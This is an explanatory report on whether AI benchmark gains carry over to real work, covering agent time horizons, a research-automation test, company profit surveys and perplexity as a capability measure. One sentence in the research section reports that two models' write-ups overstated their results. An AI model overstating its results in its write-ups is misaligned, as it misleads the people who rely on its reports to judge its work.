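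Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a far bigger gap. He looks at the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores is 26.7 hours, which he finds is 133 times the horizon of agents inside OpenAI. That implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents. But a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and the longest 50% horizon METR has measured is 27 hours. The 26.7-hour estimate is therefore probably too high even for METR's own tasks, and part of Naam's gap comes from the extrapolation.

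A gap of about ten is still large. Naam attributes it to the messiness of real work and argues that benchmark makers favor tasks a program can grade. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible. The success rate on these tasks has still risen, as benchmark scores have. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of them in March, and that rate doubled in seven months.

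### Research and profits

Epoch AI found a clearer case of strong benchmark scores not carrying over to other work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their improvement is weak evidence that they could have invented it.

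Fable 5 had led several of the tests in its launch table, and it clearly helped the people in METR's trial. It may have failed Epoch AI's task because that task required a new idea, whereas METR's participants had a program to speed up and could measure every attempt. However, Epoch AI chose a single research problem, and most human researchers would also fail to invent a particular good method on demand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

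In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though benchmark scores had risen sharply. At first glance, this seems to show a much broader failure of score gains to carry over into practical results. Developers did not choose profit as a measure, and companies care about it more than about any test.

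Slow adoption could explain the flat figure even if models have become much more capable. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees use it daily. A better model can't raise the profits of a company that hardly uses it, and even a company that adopts AI eagerly needs time to reorganize its work.

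Slow adoption can't fully explain the gap between tests and work, because the gap also appears inside OpenAI, where staff use AI heavily. But the McKinsey figure is a poor measure of capability, because it counts companies with any effect at all, so a company whose gain from AI grows tenfold is still counted once. Competition may also lead companies to pass the benefits on to customers as lower prices. So although the flat 37% is good evidence that higher scores don't quickly bring profits to more companies, it barely supports the claim that the models haven't improved.

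### Perplexity as a yardstick

Most of these outcomes are available for only a few models. OpenAI's October proofs came from one model, Epoch AI tried four on its research problem, and METR's page in May listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a time horizon. Successes also get more attention than failures, because a proof of a famous conjecture makes the news and a failed attempt usually leaves no public record. By contrast, a developer can calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for every base model it trains.

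If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually comes next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four successive tokens. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers try to reduce during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

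OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, would have suggested a slowdown. The faster fall fits the faster growth in time horizons, and it seems harder to explain by practice with a test's format, because predicting text involves no multiple-choice questions or graders.

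Later that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become, possibly measured by perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures and several objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from the results of their attempts at tasks. This stage can make a model much better at tasks without improving the base model's predictions.

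The equal-practice experiments in the previous section support both sides. Perplexity matched the tuned benchmark rankings well for base models, but less well for models already trained to follow instructions. It therefore seems a worse guide to the products people use.

The result of a perplexity comparison also depends on which text someone chooses. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 3 on code and 10 on legal documents, while model B has 4 and 8. On a text with equal amounts of both, A does slightly better, at 5.5 to B's 5.7. B does better if code makes up less than about 44% of the text.

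OpenAI's code is useful as a test because it is mostly private, so other companies' models are unlikely to have trained on it, and because predicting it well is relevant to AI research. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and it provides little evidence about ability in law or medicine. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on code in the company's own style, especially if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of it. Models from different companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity per token even when the predictions are equally good. A fair comparison between companies would need an agreed text that none of the models had seen, and a score per character instead of per token.
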